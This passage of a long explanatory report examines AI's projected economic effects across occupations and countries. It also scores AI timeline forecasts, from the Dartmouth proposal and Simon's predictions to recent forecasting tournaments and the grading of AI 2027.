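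Averages also leave out most of the disruption. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations falls 11.5% below what it would be without AI, while pay in all other occupations rises by a third. Unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9%. If their wages adjusted immediately, unemployment would stay at 2.6% but their pay would fall by 42%. Total income from work hardly changes, while income from capital rises by 81%. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of output, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI.

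### Rich and poor countries

International organisations expect AI to benefit richer countries more, mainly because more of their people work in offices. The IMF estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. All else equal, Hulten's formula would give advanced economies 2.3 times the gain of low-income countries (60/26). In 2025, IMF economists also allowed for differences in readiness and in access to data and chips, and found that the effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies.

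Differences among rich countries are smaller but still considerable. The OECD estimates gains of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for countries like the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology sectors. It expects gains up to 50% smaller in several other members of the G7.

Education may widen the gap further. Anthropic's Economic Index, which studies how people use Anthropic's models, found that the education level of users' requests closely matched that of the answers. Countries with better-educated populations may therefore get more out of the same AI, even if they don't use it more.

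Faster adoption in poorer countries could narrow the gap or reverse it. World Trade Organization simulations found that AI could raise world output by 12–13% by 2040, or about 0.8 percentage points a year. If poorer countries closed half of their gap in digital infrastructure and adopted AI more widely, incomes would rise by about 15% in low-income countries and 14% in middle-income ones. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* calls AI "a rare path to greater prosperity" for developing countries, which skipped landlines by adopting mobile phones. The Korea Times article adds that many emerging economies invest almost twice as large a share of output as the United States and Britain, and have less old infrastructure to replace.

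Its author still expects poorer countries to fall further behind. AI threatens the simple, repetitive jobs that helped earlier countries industrialise, including those of more than 17 million call-centre workers. Africa needs 21 million new jobs a year to keep up with population growth. This is a serious objection to the hopeful scenarios, because a country can adopt AI quickly and still lose the export industries that would have paid for its development.

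Task-based estimates may understate the benefits for poor countries, because they count only savings on work that people already do. If AI gave medical advice in a village that had never had a doctor, there would be no existing cost to reduce, so the estimate would show no gain.

The IMF, OECD and WTO estimates assume AI that helps with office work, and none of them extends to the 2050s. Capable robots would weaken the main reason for expecting rich countries to gain more, since AI could then do farm, factory and construction work too. Poorer countries might still benefit less, because machines save less money where wages are low.

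### What productivity statistics can show so far

According to Korinek and colleagues' starting values, AI should have raised US TFP by only about 0.3% in total by mid-2026 (0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × a gain of 0.30 to 0.45). This estimate is based on usage and trials, not on measured productivity. If it is roughly right, the United States has already had more than a third of the gain that Acemoglu expected over ten years.

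An effect this small would be very hard to see in national statistics. US labour productivity grew by more than 2% in 2024, roughly twice its average rate in the 2010s, but few firms were using AI then, so AI probably explains little of the increase. Even in late 2025, a Census Bureau survey found that only 18% of firms used it. Productivity also varies with the business cycle by more than AI would add in a year under any of the early estimates. Karger and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that AI's effect on the whole economy was still difficult to separate from ordinary fluctuations. The boom in data-centre construction makes this harder, because it raises output today whether or not the finished data centres make anyone more productive.

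The available figures therefore don't contradict either Acemoglu or Goldman Sachs. They also can't distinguish between Anthropic's scenarios, which use the same mid-2026 values for how much work AI affects and how widely people use it. Output hardly differs between the scenarios until after 2027. Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which scenario the economy is following, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). That seems realistic for the extreme scenario, in which TFP growth reaches 7.3% a year by 2030. In the modest scenario, it reaches only 1.2%, compared with 1.0% without AI, and it could take many years to tell those two rates apart.

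### Why the method cannot describe superintelligence

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. As a task becomes cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, so each further saving matters less. Korinek and colleagues therefore use exact equations. These make little difference in the substantial scenario, where they give 2.9% instead of 3.2%, but they would matter greatly if AI could do all cognitive work at almost no cost. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the result would then be a 2.6-fold increase in TFP. Over thirty years that is about three points of extra growth a year, far more than any of the early estimates. But it would be a one-time gain, and growth would slow again once AI had taken over all the cognitive tasks on the list.

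That list contains only things people already do. Someone applying the method to electric motors in 1900 could have estimated the savings in mills and laundries, but not the value of radio or computers. Korinek and colleagues allow for new tasks, but only as work for people whose old tasks AI has taken over. In their model, new tasks add nothing to output on their own. They also leave out advances in robotics, and largely for that reason don't extend their scenarios beyond 2030.

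These estimates also hold the rate of invention fixed or nearly fixed. The Effective Altruism Forum post *contra acemoglu on ai* argues that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excluded the most important ones. It suggests that wider use of computing in research could double productivity growth even without dramatic change in AI. An extra percentage point of TFP growth a year would add about 10% over a decade, roughly fourteen times Acemoglu's total.

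Korinek and colleagues include research in their model, but AI affects it only by making the economy larger, since research receives the same share of output with or without AI. Even with output 32% higher in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6% larger than without AI. If research funding stayed that much higher, the stock would eventually be about 10% larger, but this would take decades. In their model, better ideas don't lead to better AI or more automation, so they call these effects "likely a lower bound". Such a small gain is also hard to reconcile with the extreme scenario, which would probably require AI that improves itself. The model represents the benefits of that improvement as an assumption about how productive AI is at existing tasks, not as new medicines, materials or machines.

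## How predictions from the 1950s to the 2010s turned out

People have been predicting human-level AI for about seventy years, and many of the dates they gave have passed. The best-known early predictions were far too optimistic. It is less clear what this implies for today's forecasts, because some of the famous quotations are disputed or taken out of context, and the most cited statistical study of such predictions contained a serious error.

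### The famous predictions

The field of AI takes its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955. In it, McCarthy and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. They thought "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if the group was well chosen. That was optimistic, but it wasn't a forecast of human-level AI.

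Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, was much bolder. In a 1957 talk he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years late. Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually cite it from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work and in jobs that depend on face-to-face contact, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was describing human-level AI. The prediction still failed on any reading, because machines could do only a small part of people's work in 1980.

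The most extreme prediction may not be genuine. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article was also unreliable in other ways. It claimed that Shakey, a robot that could barely negotiate straight corridors, could explore the moon alone for months, and it called Alan Turing "Ronald". A safer example is Minsky's 1967 book, in which he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

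I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his central estimate had moved 16 years later in eight years.

Some sceptics were wrong as well. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation requires intuition, which he thought computers couldn't have. People now use machine translation every day. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is the usual example of a failed sceptic, but Muehlhauser considers his broader argument, that the methods of the 1960s would not lead to general intelligence, largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Critics accused Dreyfus of claiming that computers would never play good chess. He had written in a 1965 report that no program could yet play even at amateur level, and two years later a program at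 MIT beat him. Dreyfus insisted that he had been describing the programs of the time, not predicting later ones.

### How widespread the optimism was

Not everyone in the field seems to have shared the views of Simon, Minsky and Good. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. By 2022, only the last answer could still be correct.

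Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, was also cautious. At an event in 1961, he said that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer that would be very hard to invent. At the same event, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. When he offered bets on how well the machine could learn to read, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait. A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704.

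Most early papers on AI didn't mention timing, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists if he had spent under 15 hours studying the field at the time, but would probably have sided with Shannon after more than 40. He admits that he can't know this, and hindsight makes it hard to judge which arguments one would have found convincing.

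Muehlhauser also disputes that AI researchers have promised human-level AI in every generation. He places the peak of the excitement between 1956 and 1973. Investment boomed again in the 1980s, but mainly because companies were buying expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. In the collection he examined, only three predictions that gave a date for human-level AI were made between 1971 and 1992. The failed early predictions are a good reason to distrust confident experts, but a few people made them over about fifteen years, so they are not several independent failures by the whole field.

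### Armstrong and Sotala's dataset

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first large statistical study of these predictions. It used 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong converted each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if a prediction gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if it gave one. If a prediction was for something slightly below or above human level, he used the date unadjusted.

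Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. About a third of the expert predictions (21) and 13 of the non-expert ones were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their waiting times were similarly spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures. They had expected experts to do badly, because research on expertise finds that people need quick feedback to develop good judgement, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait that long for feedback.

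Four years later, Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. The public data recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert opinion, but not whether the person making it was an expert. Only 62 entries had the "expert authority" label, and experts who gave reasons for their dates had ended up among the non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups, and the journalist who wrote the *Life* article counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

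Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups look different. Every group except the last still preferred dates 10 to 25 years away, though among AI researchers outside the AGI community, almost as many chose dates more than 75 years away.

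AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a more thorough revision. AI Impacts removed duplicates, surveys that the original had counted as one person's prediction, and entries that weren't about general AI, then added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. Armstrong's coding gives each prediction a single year, and it can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart because it treats the second phrase as a range. AI Impacts instead recorded the latest date by which each person seemed to think AI probably wouldn't have arrived and the earliest date by which they seemed to think it probably would have. The medians were 2033 and 2037, respectively.

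All six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait for AI than the overall median of 30 years. The chance of this would have been about 1.6% (0.5⁶) if early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones. Apart from these early predictions, the predicted wait barely depended on when people made the prediction. It was also almost unrelated to their age, which contradicts the popular theory that people tend to predict AI within their own lifetimes.

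Both versions of the dataset have a selection problem. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. People who publish a date also tend to have something exciting to say. When AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, though only about half of the surveys showed a clear difference.

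Correcting the spreadsheet error doesn't show that experts are good at predicting AI. Most of the dates in the collection are still in the future, so the data can show whether experts and others disagree, but not which group is more accurate. The comparison with failed predictions is also limited, because a prediction could count as failed only if its date had passed by 2012. A 1970 prediction that AI would take 75 years could not yet be among the failures.

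### Grading Kurzweil and Moravec

The futurist Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is a better test because it contains many predictions for specific years. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to grade them from true to false. A separate group graded them through the volunteering site Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong repeated this with the book's predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

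| Grader | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 86% or 94% | 14% or 6% |
| Armstrong (ten statements picked at random) | 2009 | 50% | 40% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Estimates of how many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were correct range from 30% to 94%. He graded himself twice, counting 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one version and 127 of 147 in the other, so even the number of predictions isn't fixed. One passage in his book predicts that intelligent roads will be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads will remain mostly conventional. This passage is half right if counted as two predictions and wrong if counted as one.

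The percentages also don't measure how hard the predictions were. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructed graders to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so a prediction that people will breathe oxygen would count as true. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, but nobody calculated what chance would be. A fairer comparison would be with other people's predictions from 1999.

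Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were less accurate than his ten-year ones. Many of his wrong predictions for 2019 concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls in which a person could seem physically present. A reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that several of the software predictions, including usable speech recognition and translation, had come true only in the few years before 2019, so a grader in 2015 would have marked them wrong.

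Nobody seems to have graded the roboticist Hans Moravec's predictions in a comparable way, but his hardware forecast is easy to check. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that a humanlike computer would need ten trillion operations a second. He expected that speed in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Virginia Tech built a machine that fast in 2003 for about $5 million, and by 2017 a graphics card with the same peak speed cost about $700. Moravec was right about the hardware, and if anything too cautious, but neither machine had humanlike intelligence.

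Armstrong and Sotala explain this kind of error by distinguishing steady work from insight. People can predict reasonably well how long a known kind of work will take, and chips improved over several decades through work of that kind. But forecasters who predict human-level AI from faster chips also have to show that no new ideas are needed, and many skip that step. Some of the ideas behind today's AI models came well after computers had reached Moravec's figure. The same objection applies to any forecast that relies on a computing threshold, though less strongly now that researchers better understand how to turn computing power into capability.

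### Vague terms and dates still to come

Most long-range predictions can't be graded even this well. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much from old forecasting exercises with horizons of ten years or more. Forecasters were often too imprecise and rarely said how confident they were. Most exercises also had no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a good score might only mean the questions were easy.

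Even careful forecasters run into trouble with wording. When Brundage, an AI policy researcher, graded his own forecasts for 2017, he had to decide whether that year's progress counted as "impressive", the word he had used. In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated predictions that run to 2050, intending to grade himself every year (Brooks, 2019, *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*). The final verdict on some of them is more than twenty years away. Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, isn't due yet either.

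Narrow milestones with stated probabilities are much easier to score. Researchers answering AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave probabilities for many specific tasks, and Levermore (2023) checked those that should have been resolved within about five years. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Shuffling the experts' dates randomly among the tasks gave a score of 0.31, worse than their real one, which he took as slight evidence that they knew which areas would advance fastest. AI had progressed faster than they forecast in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

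### Forecasts over decades in other fields

Very few studies have scored expert forecasts over 25 years. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists for such forecasts. The last questions came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues then scored the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

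The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Among the countries in the study, nuclear status changed in 12% of cases over 25 years and borders in 23%. The table shows average Brier scores over all three periods.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
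| Others | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Always giving the overall frequency of change | about 0.077 | 0.128 |

Everyone did better than a rule that always predicted the average frequency of change, even though nobody could have known that frequency in advance. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly better than the generalists, but specialists in border disputes were not. As forecasts looked further ahead, error grew two and a half times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones. In the follow-up article *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock called the nuclear specialists' success up to 25 years ahead the surprise finding.

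The study was small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, including four and eleven nuclear specialists respectively. Tetlock and colleagues list other shortcomings, including a probability scale with steps of ten percentage points, which led forecasters to answer zero 65% of the time. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the specialists' lead depends on very few events.

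Forecasters also had to work out how risk accumulates over time. A constant yearly chance *f* gives a chance of 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T* over *T* years, so a 1% yearly risk becomes 63% over a century. Some people mistakenly add the yearly figures and get 100%, or average them and get 1%. By the same formula, a constant 3% yearly chance of AGI becomes 60% over thirty years, which is easy to underestimate.

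Tetlock and colleagues deliberately gave forecasters a fair chance by asking about slow changes with known causes and a record of past cases, but AGI has no past cases. Forecasts of computing power may still resemble the nuclear questions, because companies need years of visible preparation to build chip factories and power stations, much as governments do to build a bomb. When a forecast depends on someone having a new idea, there are no such warning signs, and nothing in the study suggests that specialists can predict the timing of that idea 25 years ahead.

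## How forecasts made since 2021 have scored

Since 2021, several groups have asked forecasters for probabilities on narrow questions about AI, most of which ran for one to four years. Enough of these questions have now resolved to show which way the forecasters erred.

### Scoring a probability

For a single event, the Brier score that Levermore used is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In 2022, forecasters estimated when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

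Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Both Brier scores are close to 1, the worst possible. The experts gave what happened nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their Brier score is only slightly better. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of that probability, separates the two groups more clearly. It is −3.8 for the superforecasters and −2.5 for the experts, and higher is better.

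Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they really believe. If someone believes the chance is *q* but answers *p*, their expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the answer, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 10% or 50%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *p* and *o*, the same person would expect 0.42 for an honest answer and 0.30 for answering 0%, so the rule would encourage false certainty.

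A single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since an event with a 2.3% probability still happens about once in 43 tries. Scores become informative over many questions, provided the forecasters gave probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by an investor, publishes predictions with deadlines but no probabilities. By its own grading, 33 of 69 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. That 48% hit rate could be good or poor, depending on how likely the predicted events were.

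### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that his group had compiled. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected scores above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high.

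On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters also slightly underestimated progress in recognising actions in videos. The fourth benchmark tests whether image recognition withstands deliberate attempts to fool it, and they slightly overestimated progress there.

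The MATH miss depended on timing. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. If it had published a day later, the record at closing would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. But Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast for 2026 from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, and 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of its range for that year, so Samotsvety was too cautious whichever day the result came out.

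Forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt registered his own predictions in July 2022, and both results for June 2023 fell well inside his range. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was slightly below his median for that benchmark, and the best MMLU score was somewhat above his median for MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he judged that the Metaculus community had done about as well as he had, followed by AI experts, superforecasters and then Hypermind. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for the second year running, as he had warned. He had also recorded the reasons for his own predictions so that he could check them against what happened. He had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH but forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

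### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to four AI results that occurred.

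| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If a group's ranges are right, actual results should land in the upper half as often as in the lower half, so the probability it gives to scores at least as high as the actual ones should average about 50%. Both groups averaged well below that. But the four results aren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected, and anyone who didn't foresee that would probably have forecast all four too low.

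The experts' better record on AI may be due more to a general expectation of rapid change than to superior knowledge. In climate technology, the same expectation made them less accurate than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

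Across all questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

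Short-range accuracy was also unrelated to beliefs about the long-range dangers of AI or other technologies. The most and least accurate quarters of participants held similar views about risks by 2100, so these scores don't help in deciding whose view of the distant future to trust.

### Survey milestones that have come due

AI Impacts' respondents gave median years for when AI would be able to do many specific tasks, and some of these forecasts can now be checked. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave AI an even chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT could do this soon after its release in late 2022. Their median year for AI translating languages about as well as a fluent amateur was 2024, which was roughly right for widely spoken languages. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that AI could download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028,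 and AI agents can already do much of this work.

A check like this makes forecasters seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress more than they did. Before its forecast date, a milestone can be counted as early if it has been reached, but it can't yet be counted as late. Scoring all the tasks over one fixed period avoids this problem. Levermore scored the 2016 survey this way and found errors in both directions.

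The Forecasting Research Institute's current expert panel has answered many questions with fixed dates, but most, including the one on time horizons at the end of 2026, have not resolved yet.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

Around the start of 2025, an AI Digest survey drew 421 forecasters, mostly through social media and a newsletter. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2030, much earlier than most AI researchers expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the outcomes.

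| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
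| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks. They were very accurate on two of the five benchmarks and too low on Cybench. Epoch AI judged the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it wrote its analysis when the best score was 66.3%, and a later correction doubled the forecast's error to nearly 13 percentage points.

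Software was the one area where the forecasters expected too much, and flaws in the test may be part of the reason. Epoch AI doubted this because it estimated that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty. But OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that hadn't seen the expected answers in training would struggle to score much above 84%, so it probably couldn't have reached the forecast of 88%.

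The revenue error was larger. The $4.7 billion starting value used an outdated figure for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling from the correct starting value would have given only $19.2 billion.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gave the forecasts an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, and OpenAI itself decided the outcomes.

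One year of benchmark results can't settle the disagreement over when AI will be able to do most work, because some people expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that point is decades away. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that, taken naively, the accurate benchmark forecasts suggest AI is on track for the group's 2030 date. But forecasters with later dates were just as accurate.

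### Grading *AI 2027*

Before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a detailed scenario in a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". It held up unusually well, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose writer helped to write *AI 2027*. The post predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

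*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its writers to grade them by pace. A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later. OpenAI took six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

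AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what *AI 2027* predicted. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the project averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project's reason for preferring the lower figures is sensible, since the main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of computing power produces, but the choice changes the result by up to 26 percentage points.

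A pace can then stretch the rest of the scenario:

Adjusted date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) / pace

In the scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 49 months after publication, between December 2027 and May 2029. The project then moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and research staff.

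By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was using 75% as its working figure, within a range of 70–90%. Not all of the increase came from faster progress, because the project had also changed which predictions it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of the worst misses, a forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified when the best actual score was 74.5%. It also dropped the computing-power predictions for late 2025, so the net effect of the changes isn't obvious.

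The scenario scored lowest on how much AI speeds up AI research. One of its writers said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly due to a lower estimate of the initial speed-up, not to slow growth afterwards. Revenue grew faster than predicted. The scenario's leading company earned $55 billion a year in 2026, while Anthropic's annual run rate passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.

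Predictions about people and governments did worse. The project says its biggest error was in predicting public concern about AI, though it thinks the survey it used may be a poor measure. The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. It also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the project estimated the real lead at no more than two months.

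This grading provides little evidence about the scenario's most important claim, that progress will accelerate sharply, because it covers the period before the predicted acceleration. Early in 2026, METR's 80% time horizon was progressing at 1.04 times the pace in one version of the forecast. But in that version, the horizon reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of the year. The Mythos preview's horizon in May was just over three hours. To reach 120 hours by the end of the year, the horizon would have to double 5.3 times in about eight months, or once every six or seven weeks. Recently it has doubled about every four months.

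The scenario was also faster than some of its writers expected. Eli Lifland now thinks his own forecast of 2030 for the main coding milestone looks more accurate than the earlier date from the group's model. The 65% pace therefore scores the published scenario and doesn't mean that everyone who worked on it was too optimistic.

Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions for 2026, five that she thought about 80% likely and five about 20% likely. Those probabilities imply that about five should come true by December. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that two had clearly come true by mid-August: AI systems had finished a Pokémon game without special help and scored perfectly at the Mathematical Olympiad. A simple visual novel made from a short prompt probably counted too. AI had also proved enough new theorems to meet the spirit of her prediction about mathematics papers,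 though perhaps not the wording. Nobody had shown an AI organising a wedding, and even a child's birthday party was doubtful.

Cotra estimates that milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than she predicted, but she relied heavily on AI models to help with the scoring. She also chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

### Predictions that were too fast

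The boldest predictions with specific dates have often failed. In 2024 Elon Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, though it notes that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge. "Any single human" is a demanding standard because it includes good researchers. In March 2026 OpenAI's agents could still complete fewer than a quarter of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, well short of what a good researcher can do.

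Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't specify whose code he meant. AI wasn't writing 90% of code across the software industry by September 2025. Anthropic's own figure for AI's share of its merged code was still only "more than 80%" in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. He said only that AI might be writing essentially all code in twelve months, so that claim can't strictly be false, but it didn't happen on time either. His 2024 statement that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer, is compatible with any outcome.

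*2025 in AI predictions* also covers less famous failures. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and none did. His Brier score on that question was 0.36. Because he gave a number, his forecast can count towards a record of how often his 60% predictions come true, which is harder to do with Musk's "probably".

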